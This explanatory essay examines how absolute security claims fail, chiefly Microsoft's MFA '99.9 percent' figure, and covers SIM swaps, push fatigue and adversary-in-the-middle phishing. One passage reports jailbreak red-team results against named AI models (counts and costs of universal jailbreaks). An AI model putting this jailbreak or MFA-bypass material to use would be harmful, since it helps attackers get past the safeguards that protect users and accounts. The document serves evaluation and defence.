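# Absolute security claims, how they fail, and how to word claims about AI safeguards

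## What an absolute security claim says

An absolute security claim is a statement that a measure makes some kind of attack impossible, or nearly so, with few or no conditions. Companies have made such claims about databases and login methods, and AI developers face the same question of wording when they describe their measures to prevent harm. Many of these claims are partly true. The problem is usually what they omit, such as who the attacker is and which parts of the system they cover.

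*All your creds are belong to us!* (2019), by Alex Weinert of Microsoft, describes one such case. The account's owner had followed the usual advice, and the account required two-step verification, by text message and through Microsoft's Authenticator app. Attackers still broke in and changed the password. The owner used the app to recover the account, but the attackers changed the password again and removed the app from the account. Removing it must have taken a second proof of identity, so Weinert's team asked the owner to check the phone. The SIM card had stopped working. Someone had tricked the phone company's support staff into moving the owner's number to a phone that the attackers controlled, which is called a SIM swap. The attackers already had the password, probably from phishing, guessing or an earlier leak.

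Microsoft locked the account and returned it because the owner could prove their identity. The owner's phone company account now has a PIN, and a hardware login key has replaced the phone number. "MFA had failed," Weinert wrote. In the same post, he urged everyone to turn MFA on, since attacks that get past it were so rare that Microsoft had no good statistics on them. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who had heard only that two-step verification stops attackers would have had no reason to expect the takeover.

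### Logins, safeguards and threat models

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a user to give at least two kinds of proof to log in. NIST's *Multi Factor Authentication*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists the kinds as something you know (such as a password), something you have (such as a phone) and something you are (such as a fingerprint). In a typical login, the user types a password and then a short code that the site sends to their phone. A thief who has only the password can't log in. But entering a code sent by text message proves only that someone controls the phone number, and a convincing caller can get the phone company to move that number to another SIM card.

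The corresponding word for AI is safeguard, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and confine AI agents to closed environments where they cannot affect outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also includes measures that keep malicious users off a system and maintenance measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Jailbreaks are inputs people write to get past safeguards and make a model give help its developer meant it to refuse.

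Whether a password code or an AI filter holds depends on who is attacking. Security engineers state their assumptions about this in a threat model, which describes who attacks and with what access, skill, money and time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, divides the threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Text-message codes do very well against a stranger trying stolen passwords on thousands of accounts at once. The same codes did nothing to protect the account from 2019 against someone who had picked out one victim and was willing to talk a phone company's staff into a mistake.

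### Four kinds of claim

The plainest kind of security claim is absolute. In November 2001, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, unveiled an advertising campaign for the company's database software. The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002) quotes the slogan: "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." The slogan covers any attacker at any time, so a single break-in refutes it, at least if its words have their ordinary meaning.

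A near-absolute claim includes a number, as in the title of Microsoft's *One simple action you can take to prevent 99.9 percent of attacks* (2019). The number makes the claim look more careful than "unbreakable" and also much harder to refute, because it already allows for some failures. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) makes this point about image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes and that an attacker can fool by slightly changing a picture. If a developer reports that a classifier gets 90 percent of pictures right under attack, one more picture that fools it does not refute the claim. If the developer instead certifies that no change below a certain size can alter the answer for a given picture, a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

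A rate also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. Jung and Szyller planted a few pictures with false labels in the training data, choosing ones they expected to lie close to the border between two classes. They then measured how often a slight change to a planted picture brought back its true label. With one widely used defence and 1 percent of the training pictures planted, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82 percent of normal pictures, while the attack on planted pictures succeeded on 91.10 percent of those the model had learned. Because the planted pictures were built to be weak, the higher figure shows how far the weakest cases can be from the average, but it doesn't estimate what an attacker would achieve in practice.

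Unscoped claims rest on a word such as "robust" or "secure" and give neither a number nor a limit. Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving safely "in a wide range of circumstances", which is reasonable for a glossary but leaves open which circumstances a developer has in mind. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human experts and attack algorithms can consistently get round the safeguards of the most advanced AI systems, though developers have greatly raised the effort this takes. When a developer calls its safeguards robust, a customer may well understand that attacks fail, even though the developer may mean that they now take more effort.

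Claims of necessity take the form "you are not secure unless you do X." Weinert came close to one when he called MFA "the least you can do if you are at all serious" about protecting an account. No possible observation can refute such a claim, as Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, because nobody can ever observe that a system without X is secure. The advice still sounds modest because it guarantees nothing to those who follow it.

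### Four ways in which a claim fails

Some claims are false when they are made. While Oracle was advertising an unbreakable product, the British researcher David Litchfield had already found at least seven holes in the company's software. One of the more serious holes predated the slogan and had been in every version of the database server since at least Oracle 8, released in 1999. Litchfield's firm, NGSSoftware, opened a paper by contradicting Ellison by name and stating that Oracle 9 is breakable.

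Other claims are true only of attackers at the time the claims are made. A one-time code stops a phisher who only collects passwords. Weinert reported that as more companies began to require MFA, some phishers moved to fake sites that relay the whole login, including the code, to the real site as it happens. He explained that most had not switched because fewer than 10 percent of users in Microsoft's business accounts used MFA in a given month, and until that changed there was "little reason for attackers to evolve". The low break-in rate of 2019 therefore depended partly on which attacks attackers found worthwhile, and that can change without any change to the login system.

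A claim may also be true of one part of a system while people read it as covering the whole. Nothing in Weinert's description suggests that anyone broke the Authenticator app. The attackers bypassed it through text messages, which the account also accepted, and a phone company's help desk, which no account setting could control.

Finally, a claim can be too vague to be wrong, as Oracle's answer to its critics shows. Mary Ann Davidson, its chief security officer, explained that "unbreakable" referred to fourteen independent security evaluations that the database server had passed, and to the company's commitment to secure development. iTnews' *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise* records that by 2003 she conceded that absolute security was not possible and said the word was about assurance. No hole in the software could disprove a claim with that meaning. Davidson also argued that the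 campaign forced Oracle to live up to its words and pushed competitors to improve. Litchfield himself accepted her explanation. Bruce Schneier, then technology chief at the security firm Counterpane, did not, and pointed out that "unbreakable" has a meaning in English. Schneier has the better argument, because Oracle defended only a weaker meaning than the one customers had relied on when they bought the software.

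The conditions in a claim can also be vague. Herley's example is a warning about what will happen "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". If the attack never comes, whoever gave the warning can always say that no attacker was motivated enough.

### Falsifiable and calibrated

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Carlini and colleagues treat falsifiability as a basic requirement of science and argue that a defence without a threat model usually fails it in one of two ways. If the attacker may do anything, including tampering with the model's internal numbers, anyone can refute the claim and nobody learns anything from the refutation. If the limits on the attacker are unstated, the defender can dismiss every successful attack as one the defence was never meant to stop. When a threat model is stated, an attacker who steps outside it may learn something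 important about how little the defence is worth in practice, but has not refuted the claim.

Even the person who made a claim benefits from its being open to refutation. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to propose that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do for Popper and mathematical proofs do for Lakatos. For example, the SIM swap shows that "two-step verification protects this account" needs a condition about who can move the phone number, and adding that condition improves the claim.

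Calibration, unlike falsifiability, is a property of a source rather than of a single statement. A source is calibrated if the statements it makes with 90 percent confidence turn out true about 90 percent of the time. Suppose two vendors each sell ten AI filters. The first says of every filter that nobody will break it in June, a claim that one break would falsify. If testers break four of the ten, the vendor was certain ten times and wrong four times, which is very poor calibration. The second vendor gives each of its filters a 90 percent chance of getting through June unbroken, and testers break one. That record matches the vendor's stated confidence, as good calibration requires, but no single break could have falsified any of the ten statements, because each allowed for a break.

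Only the second vendor's whole record can count as evidence against its claim. If the filters fail independently and the 90 percent is right, four or more filters in ten would break only about 1.3 percent of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If a vendor makes only one such forecast, outsiders have almost no way to judge its accuracy.

### The parts of a complete claim

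*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, advises researchers to make specific, testable claims. Its example sentence states an accuracy of 90 percent, a limit on how far the attacker may alter each image, and the condition that the attacker has full access to the model's workings. Those details are enough for another laboratory to try to disprove it. For a product on sale, a reader also needs to know exactly which system the sentence describes and when it was true.

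*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research group FAR.AI, supplies all of this. Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as jailbreaks that succeed on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas of misuse, such as cyberattacks. They tested named versions of four commercial models in the week of July 13, 2026, and measured the number of universal jailbreaks found and the average cost of finding one. The attacker had a toolkit of common jailbreak methods and either combined them at random or had expert help, but did not keep adjusting an attack to the model's replies. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Neither random search nor the experts found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues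 add that this result "does not guarantee security", and the description of the attacker shows why, since the tests did not include a more persistent one.

A complete claim names an outcome, a system, an attacker, a measure and a date. A product's name is not enough to specify the system and the date, but it seems to be, so people are perhaps most likely to skimp on those two. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A newer version also does not always resist attack better. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), resistance to matched attacks rose markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell most of the way back in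 the minor update that followed.

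## The claim that multi-factor login blocks 99.9 percent of attacks

Since 2019, Microsoft has used the figure of 99.9 percent for three easily confused measures: the share of attacks that MFA stops, the share of compromised accounts that had no MFA, and the reduction in an account's risk once MFA is on. The company's own data support a figure of about 99.2 percent for the reduction in risk. That is a very large effect, but it leaves about eight times as much risk as 99.9 percent would.

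### One number, several claims

The broadest wording is in Microsoft's post of August 2019. Its title and a graphic near the top both refer to 99.9 percent of attacks. The body text is a little narrower, stating that MFA can block "over 99.9 percent of account compromise attacks". The post gives no data or method, and links to an earlier post by Weinert on why passwords don't matter for more detail. It also mentions an exception that the title leaves out. Some older programs, many of them for email, log in through "legacy" protocols that cannot ask for a second proof, and attackers look for these protocols even at companies that require MFA for most other uses.

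Weinert wrote in an October 2019 post for Microsoft that the rate of compromise for accounts with any kind of MFA is "less than 0.1% of the general population". This could mean either that attackers get into fewer than one in a thousand MFA accounts or that the rate for MFA accounts is less than a thousandth of the rate for everyone. If attackers compromise 0.5 percent of all accounts in a month, the first reading implies at least a fivefold improvement and the second at least a thousandfold one. Weinert seems to have meant the second, since he ended by calling any form of MFA more than 99.9 percent better than nothing.

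Weinert and his colleague Lee Walker presented an actual measurement a few months later at the RSA security conference in San Francisco. The Register's *Enable that MF-ing MFA* quotes Weinert as saying that if an account is compromised, "there's a 99.9 per cent chance that it did not have MFA". This figure describes accounts that attackers had already entered and does not measure how many attacks MFA had stopped. About 40 percent of the break-ins came from password spraying, in which attackers try a few common passwords on many accounts. Another 40 percent came from reused passwords that had leaked from other sites. In both cases the attacker has only a password, which is the situation MFA handles best.

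Reports of the talk disagree about which accounts the numbers describe. The Register says that 0.5 percent of business accounts are compromised each month and that 11 percent is the global rate of MFA adoption. Slashdot's *99.9% of Compromised Accounts Did Not Use Multi-Factor Authentication, Says Microsoft*, which excerpts a ZDNet article, applies the 0.5 percent to all Microsoft accounts and the 11 percent to business accounts only. The Register is probably right about the compromise rate, because it quotes Weinert saying "enterprise accounts". Microsoft's count of about 1.2 million compromised accounts in January 2020 also supports this, since it is 0.5 percent of 240 million accounts, far fewer than Microsoft's more than a billion monthly users. So it is reasonable, though not certain, to read all three figures as describing business accounts.

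### The risk left over at 11 percent adoption

Suppose 110,000 of a million business accounts have MFA and 890,000 don't. At Weinert's rate, attackers compromise 5,000 of the million in a month. If 99.9 percent of the compromised accounts lacked MFA, 4,995 were without it and 5 had it. The monthly risk is then 5 in 110,000 (0.0045 percent) with MFA and 4,995 in 890,000 (0.56 percent) without it. The risk for an account with MFA is therefore 0.81 percent of the risk for an account without it, which is 99.2 percent lower.

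If the reduction had been 99.9 percent, attackers would have broken into fewer than one of the 110,000 protected accounts that month instead of five. The difference hardly matters to a single user, whose risk is tiny either way, but it means a company has to prepare for eight times as many break-ins.

The general formula needs only two numbers. If *a* is the share of all accounts that have MFA and *s* is the share of compromised accounts that have it, then

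relative risk = (*s* / *a*) ÷ ((1 − *s*) / (1 − *a*)).

The estimated risk reduction is the same whether attackers enter 0.5 percent of accounts a month or 5 percent, but it depends heavily on how many accounts have MFA. Suppose only 0.1 percent did. Then 99.9 percent of compromised accounts would lack MFA even if it did nothing, because 99.9 percent of all accounts lacked it. With 1 percent adoption, the same statistic would imply a risk reduction of about 90 percent. It would imply a reduction of 99.9 percent only if half of all accounts had MFA. Weinert and Walker gave the adoption rate, 11 percent, in their talk, so a careful listener could have done this calculation. People who see the 99.9 percent figure repeated without the adoption rate cannot.

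If "99.9" was rounded from a figure between 99.85 and 99.95, the implied reduction is between about 98.8 and 99.6 percent, which is still below the claimed 99.9 percent.

### Microsoft's measurement from 2022

*How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect more directly, using Microsoft business accounts from April 22 to September 22, 2022. All six authors, including Weinert, worked at Microsoft.

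Microsoft doesn't know how many accounts attackers have entered, and this was the main difficulty for Meyer and colleagues. A user who notices a break-in may just change the password and tell nobody, and an administrator who hears of it may not report it to Microsoft. Specialists can examine an account's logs and decide whether someone broke in, but there are far too many suspicious accounts for them to examine every one. Meyer and colleagues therefore borrowed the benchmark-multiplier method from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate things people underreport, such as drug use. Suppose a clinic's records show that it has treated exactly 200 drug users, and a survey suggests that one drug user in ten goes to that clinic. Multiplying the benchmark, 200, by the multiplier, ten, gives an estimate of about 2,000 drug users in total.

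The benchmark was the set of accounts that specialists had reviewed after suspicious activity. Among these, attackers had compromised 1,525 accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it. Meyer and colleagues then used random samples of accounts to estimate what share of all compromised accounts the benchmark included. The estimates were 2.20 to 3.01 percent for accounts with MFA and 0.18 to 0.26 percent for accounts without it. They divided the counts by these shares, corrected for a small bias that the division introduces, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different plausible shares. The middle estimates were 59,414 compromised accounts with MFA and 7,085,925 without it.

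That is 0.0079 percent of all accounts in the group with MFA and 1.0071 percent in the group without. The formula medical researchers use for vaccine effectiveness gives a reduction in risk of 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22 percent.

This agrees closely with the 2020 talk once the growth in MFA adoption is taken into account. Meyer and colleagues also calculated the statistic used in the talk, the share of compromised accounts that had no MFA, and found 99.17 percent instead of 99.9. The share that did have MFA had therefore risen about eightfold, but far more accounts had MFA by then. The study's rates and totals imply that about half of the accounts had it, and Meyer and colleagues report that adoption had grown by more than 400 percent since 2019. Combining their 99.22 percent reduction with the old adoption rate of 11 percent gives 99.90 percent of compromised accounts without MFA, which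 matches Weinert's figure. On these numbers, the protection hardly changed between 2020 and 2022.

The study's weak point is its multipliers. Meyer and colleagues multiplied the count of compromised accounts with MFA by about 39 and the count of those without MFA by about 466. This lowered the share of compromised accounts in the benchmark that had MFA from 9 percent to 0.8 percent. The calculation assumes that reviewers caught compromised accounts about twelve times as often when they had MFA. That may well be true, perhaps because Microsoft automatically challenged suspicious logins on those accounts, which left more for a reviewer to notice, but Meyer and colleagues don't explain it. With equal multipliers, the reduction would be about 91 percent. Sampling error is a much smaller worry, since using the ends of the published ranges gives a reduction between about 98.9 and 99.4 percent.

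The study also reports that more than 99.99 percent of accounts with MFA "remained secure" over the five months. This is true and sounds even better than the slogan, but it doesn't show how much MFA helped, because about 99 percent of accounts without MFA also remained secure. Measuring the benefit requires comparing the two groups. Attackers got into about 101 of every 10,000 accounts without MFA and fewer than one of every 10,000 with it.

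### When the attacker already has the password

Meyer and colleagues also ran a test that is much closer to what people probably mean by "attacks blocked". They took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked between April and September 2022 and examined the 30 days before the leak was discovered. They confirmed from the logs that an attacker had tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts with MFA. MFA kept the attacker out of 98.56 percent of these accounts and failed on the other 1.44 percent, or about 113 accounts. If it had blocked 99.9 percent of these attacks, it would have failed on about eight.

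Codes generated by the Microsoft Authenticator app failed in 0.99 percent of cases, approval requests sent to the app in 0.97 percent, and codes sent by text message in 1.66 percent. The app's failure rate was about 41 percent lower than that of text messages, but the success rates differed by less than one percentage point, at 99.0 percent for the app and 98.3 percent for text messages. Meyer and colleagues call text messages 40.8 percent less effective than the app, which is confusing because the figure compares failure rates.

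The paper also describes the 98.56 percent as a reduction in risk, although this part of the study had no comparison group without MFA. That description is right only if an attacker who had the password could have broken into nearly every account without MFA. This is plausible, since those accounts required only a password.

The data from 2022 thus give a value for each of the four quantities that Microsoft's statements had run together:

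| Quantity | Group it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | Accounts with MFA that someone attacked with the right password | 98.56 percent |
| Compromised accounts without MFA | All compromised accounts | 99.17 percent |
| Reduction in risk | Accounts with MFA compared with accounts without | 99.22 percent |
| Accounts left unharmed | All accounts with MFA | 99.99 percent (without MFA: 98.99 percent) |

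All four figures round to 99 percent or more, which may be why people have mixed them up. Defenders have to plan for the failure rates, which range from less than 0.01 percent to 1.44 percent.

### How the result depends on the attacker

An average over all attacks doesn't separate attackers by how determined they were. Google did so in a year-long study with university researchers. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) tested fourteen kinds of login challenge against more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts. A login challenge is an extra proof that Google demands only when a login or account recovery request looks suspicious, so it isn't quite the same as MFA at every login.

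Google (2019) announced the results on its security blog, and people have quoted them in ways that seem to conflict. One set of figures is for users who had simply added a recovery phone number to their account. The others, which *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking* (2019) reproduces from the same announcement, are for particular challenges:

| Protection | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
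|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery phone number on the account | up to 100 percent | 99 percent | 66 percent |
| Code sent by text message | 100 percent | 96 percent | 76 percent |
| Prompt on the user's own device | 100 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

Meyer and colleagues quote 100, 96 and 76 percent as Google's results for challenges and MFA in general, but Google reported those numbers for text-message codes alone. They add that the percentages apply only to attacked accounts, so they can't be compared with the 99.22 percent.

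Text-message codes stopped every bot attack but let through about one targeted attack in four, so any single percentage for "attacks blocked" depends on the mix of attackers. If 99 percent of the attacks on a service came from bots, 0.9 percent from bulk phishers and 0.1 percent from people after one particular victim, text-message codes would block 99.94 percent, and the service could honestly advertise "over 99.9 percent". If half the attacks came from bots, 40 percent from bulk phishers and 10 percent from targeted attackers, the same codes would block 96 percent. For an activist or a company's finance director, the last column of Google's figures is the relevant measure of risk.

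Google also found in one experiment that 38 percent of legitimate users didn't have their phone at hand when challenged, and 34 percent couldn't remember their secondary email address. Google gave this as its reason for not challenging every login.

### What account data leave out

Nobody assigned MFA to these accounts at random, as researchers would assign a vaccine in a trial. In a business, the administrator decides who must use it, and administrators who require MFA may also be stricter about other things. According to The Register, Microsoft's "security defaults" setting, switched on for new Office 365 customers from October 2019, enforces use of the Authenticator app and also turns off legacy login. Turning off legacy login is associated with a 67 percent lower likelihood of compromise, according to the RSA talk. Some of the difference between accounts with and without MFA may therefore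 come from turning off legacy login. Selection can also make MFA look less effective than it is, because companies often give it first to the accounts attackers most want. We can't tell from the data which bias is larger.

The estimate may also miss compromises that nobody detected. Specialists reviewed accounts that had shown suspicious activity, and an intruder who behaves much like the owner may never trigger a review. The multiplier corrects for this only if the random samples include compromises that the reviews missed. Someone who can get past MFA is probably more skilled than someone who guesses passwords, and so may be better at staying hidden. If the true number of compromised MFA accounts in 2022 had been twice the estimate, the reduction in risk would still be large, but it would fall from 99.22 to about 98.4 percent, doubling the remaining risk.

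The 99.9 percent figure is even less informative if it counts attempts instead of accounts, because ordinary passwords also "block" more than 99.9 percent of attempts, most of which are wrong guesses. In August 2019 Microsoft reported more than 300 million fraudulent sign-in attempts a day, or about 9 billion a month. With 1.2 million accounts compromised a month, that is about 7,500 attempts for every compromised account. About 99.99 percent of attempts were therefore failing when nearly nine in ten business accounts had no MFA. This comparison is rough, since the two figures are from different months and may not cover the same accounts.

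Newer data show the same problem with a low percentage. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) analysed a password-spraying campaign against 12.2 million accounts. In only 1.5 percent of the login attempts, the attacker had the right username and password but was stopped by MFA. In 45 percent, the username was valid but the password was wrong. Microsoft rightly warns that the 1.5 percent reflects how few of those accounts had MFA, not how well MFA works. The same warning should apply when the percentage is high and makes MFA look good.

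Break-ins also differ in how much damage they do. The Register points out that Microsoft counted compromised accounts without stating how far each compromise went, and that the attacker's aim could be anything from sending spam to stealing secrets and gaining wider access. An administrator's account counts the same as an intern's. If the few attackers who get past MFA tend to pick valuable targets, as seems likely given the effort required, a 99 percent reduction in compromised accounts could come with a smaller reduction in losses.

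### The warning about adoption

The best reason not to project any of these figures into the future is that attackers had little reason to evolve while under 10 percent of business users used MFA, as Weinert noted in his October 2019 post for Microsoft. He thought nearly all the common methods, including text messages, email codes and app approvals, were open to relatively cheap attacks. He advised turning MFA on immediately because doing so "takes you out of reach of most attacks", partly because attackers had easier targets. Some of that advantage would shrink as more people adopted MFA.

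Adoption then rose to about 11 percent in January 2020 and, according to Meyer and colleagues, to about half of business accounts in 2022. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* gives 41 percent of enterprise customers in 2024, which probably reflects a different way of counting, not a decline. If attackers had adapted as quickly as accounts adopted MFA, the reduction in risk should have shrunk by 2022, but it was still about 99.2 percent. Weinert's warning had not come true by then, at least not on a scale detectable in account data.

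Since then, the share of attacks that don't target passwords seems to have grown. According to ITPro, Microsoft's report for 2024 put password attacks at more than 99 percent of all attacks on identities, meaning attacks on accounts and the systems that manage them. In the 2025 report, password spraying and other guessing made up "more than 97%" of the attacks that Microsoft's tools flagged between April and June 2025. The categories may not match exactly, but the remainder rose from under 1 percent to nearly 3 percent. Most of it, 2.4 percent of the total, was malware stealing session tokens, the data that keep a user logged in after the second proof. Fake sites that relay a login as it happens accounted for 0.24 percent, and direct attacks on MFA for 0.0033 percent. Direct attacks are so rare partly because attackers have ways to avoid MFA altogether.

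### What "over 99 percent" refers to now

By 2025 Microsoft's standard wording had changed from "99.9 percent" to "over 99 percent", but the figure was still attached to several different claims. Microsoft's 2025 report says that MFA blocks over 99 percent of unauthorised access attempts, that modern MFA reduces the risk of compromise by more than 99 percent, and that modern MFA prevents over 99 percent of identity-based attacks. It also says that MFA stops the attacker in over 99 percent of cases in which the attacker has a valid username and password. Microsoft gives no method alongside any of these statements. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the report, uses the claim about identity-based attacks in its advice to individuals.

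Of the four claims, the one about reduced risk has the best support because it matches the 99.22 percent from 2022. The figure for attackers who have the password is slightly higher than the 98.56 percent that Meyer and colleagues measured. It may be right for the stronger methods, since it appears in a recommendation to adopt phishing-resistant MFA, which checks that the site is genuine before completing a login.

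The claim about identity-based attacks is hard to reconcile with the report's own breakdown. If malware that steals session tokens makes up 2.4 percent of these attacks, and MFA doesn't stop someone who already holds a token, then MFA can prevent at most about 97.6 percent of them. Microsoft may be counting attacks differently in the two places, but readers can't tell. The problem with the claim about access attempts is that most attempts fail anyway.

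Microsoft introduced that last claim with the words "No matter how much the cyber threat landscape changes". No data from 2022 or 2025 could support those words, and they contradict what Weinert wrote for the company six years earlier. The report also describes attackers turning to stolen tokens, and to the accounts that programs use to log in to other programs, as companies strengthen their staff's logins.

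Microsoft's most recent summary is more restrained. The web page for the *Digital Defense Report 2026*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys (login credentials that work only with the genuine site) among "the best safeguards against cyber attacks" but gives no percentage for them (Microsoft, 2026). It also lists tight control of powerful accounts and the removal of unneeded access rights, whereas the 2019 slogan promoted MFA alone as "one simple action".

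Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report on the company's internal security programme, gives a similar figure of 99.97 percent for phishing-resistant MFA. This figure measures how widely Microsoft has rolled out the stronger login in its own systems. A company could reach the same coverage with a login method that stopped only half of all attacks. But the report uses the word "protects", so someone who remembers the 2019 slogan could easily mistake the figure for a success rate.

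## How attackers got past multi-factor login

MFA protects an account only if several assumptions hold. The codes must reach only the owner. The owner must approve only logins they started themselves, and only on the genuine site. The session must then stay with the person who logged in. Attackers have found a way around each of these assumptions, usually without breaking any cryptography. Most fixes address only one assumption.

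### SIM swaps

Text-message codes are only as safe as the phone company's checks on callers who ask to move a number. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) tested those checks in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*. The researchers opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned the carriers and asked to move each account's number to a new SIM card. The callers played an attacker who began with only the victim's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten.

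The carriers moved the number in 39 of the 50 cases. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon did so all ten times, Tracfone six times and US Mobile three times. The three large carriers accepted details of recent calls or payments as proof of identity, which an outsider could obtain. At Tracfone and US Mobile, the callers never passed a check, and all nine swaps succeeded because staff skipped it. One right answer was generally enough, even if the caller had failed several other questions.

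In 2021 Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, cited the study in support of new rules. On the study's website, Lee and colleagues quote her as saying that, according to their research, US attackers who try a SIM swap succeed four times out of five. The study can't support that claim, because the 78 percent describes the researchers' own calls about prepaid accounts, which made up 21 percent of US wireless connections at the time. The rate also ranged from 30 to 100 percent depending on the carrier, so a different choice of carriers would have given a different average. Lee and colleagues also tried one contract account at each of three carriers and found tentative signs of stronger checks. Real attackers may do better than the callers did, because they can research a victim and improvise, but nobody had measured how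 often real attempts succeed.

The same study found that 83 of 145 websites offering login codes by text message or phone call recommended or required a setup that an attacker could defeat with a SIM swap and the password. At 17 websites, a SIM swap alone was enough, because users could both reset the password and receive the login code by text message. Lee and colleagues reported the problem to all 17 companies, and nine left it unfixed.

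Users can fix this by replacing text messages with an authenticator app or a hardware key, and by removing their phone number as a backup. Carriers can fix the problem at its source. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. The FCC (2023) adopted rules requiring carriers to use secure checks before moving a number and to notify the customer immediately of any request. But in July 2024 the FCC suspended the compliance deadline for all of these rules until the White House budget office had reviewed their paperwork requirements, according to tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024).

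Reported losses have nevertheless fallen sharply, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center:

| Year | SIM swap complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | $17,900 |

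Losses from SIM swaps fell by 64 percent in two years, while the number of complaints fell by only 10 percent. Carriers may have tightened their checks before the rules required it, or the owners of the most valuable accounts may have stopped relying on text messages. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so a SIM swap that ended in a stolen investment account could be counted as another type. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,700 complaints about criminals who took over accounts by posing as a bank's support staff, with losses of $359.7 million, so the small and shrinking figures for SIM swaps don't mean that account takeovers are rare.

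### Push fatigue

Many companies replaced typed codes with a request on the user's phone, which the user approves with a tap. This depends on people approving only their own logins. In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's internal systems through an outside contractor's account. Uber thought the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on a criminal marketplace, after malware infected the contractor's own device. The attacker tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request. This blocked the attacker at first, but eventually the contractor accepted a request. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and tools such as the company's Slack. Someone who claimed responsibility told security researchers that he had sent requests for more than an hour and then messaged the contractor, posing as Uber's IT department.

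Microsoft reported in the same month that about 1 percent of users accept a simple approval request the first time it appears. The risk is much higher for a company than for a single account. If an attacker has working passwords for 100 employees, and each employee has an independent 1 percent chance of approving a single unexpected request, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

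Number matching fixes this. The login page shows a number, and the user must type it into the app before the login goes through. Someone who hasn't started a login has no number to type, so approving a request by accident or out of weariness no longer lets an attacker in. Microsoft began requiring number matching for approval requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

Number matching works only if the victim doesn't learn the number shown on the attacker's login page. A caller posing as the IT department can tell the victim the number. A fake site that relays the real login page also shows the number, and the victim then types it into the app, believing the login is their own.

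### Adversary-in-the-middle phishing

Adversary-in-the-middle phishing uses the fake sites that Weinert described in 2019, which relay traffic between the victim and the real site. The victim sees the real site's replies and completes a real login, including MFA. The real site then issues a session token, which the attacker keeps. The token lets the attacker use the account from their own browser, and the site doesn't ask for MFA again until the session ends.

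In July 2022 Microsoft described a campaign of this kind that had targeted more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021. The attackers used the stolen sessions to read victims' email and insert themselves into conversations about payments. In one case they started the fraud within five minutes of the theft. The 10,000 figure covers all the organisations targeted, so it doesn't show how many lost an account.

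Criminals now rent out the necessary software. One of the most popular services, Tycoon 2FA, appeared in August 2023, and Cloudflare's *Threat brief* (2026) reports that the company disrupted it in March 2026. Three months later CloudSEK, a security firm, found another service, BigBear 2.0, and gained administrator access to its control panel. Aggarwal (2026), a researcher at CloudSEK, reports 42 servers over the life of the campaign and at least five criminal customers. All the attacks were on Microsoft 365 accounts. The panel held 5,137 records connected with 461 organisations in more than 40 countries, including 1,032 passwords, 4,148 session cookies (the form in which a browser stores session tokens) and 474 complete logins in which the attackers had defeated MFA.

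The 474 complete logins are 9.2 percent of the records, not of the attempts, because someone who deleted the phishing email would have left no stolen data to record. The attackers completed logins at 258 of the 461 organisations, the number that eSecurity Planet's *BigBear 2.0 Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA at 258 Organizations* (2026) gives in its title. Websites set cookies at several stages of a login, so many of the 4,148 stolen cookies probably came from logins that the victim never finished. But IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) describes each cookie as a working key to somebody's mailbox, which would imply almost nine times as many break-ins as the 474 that Aggarwal counts.

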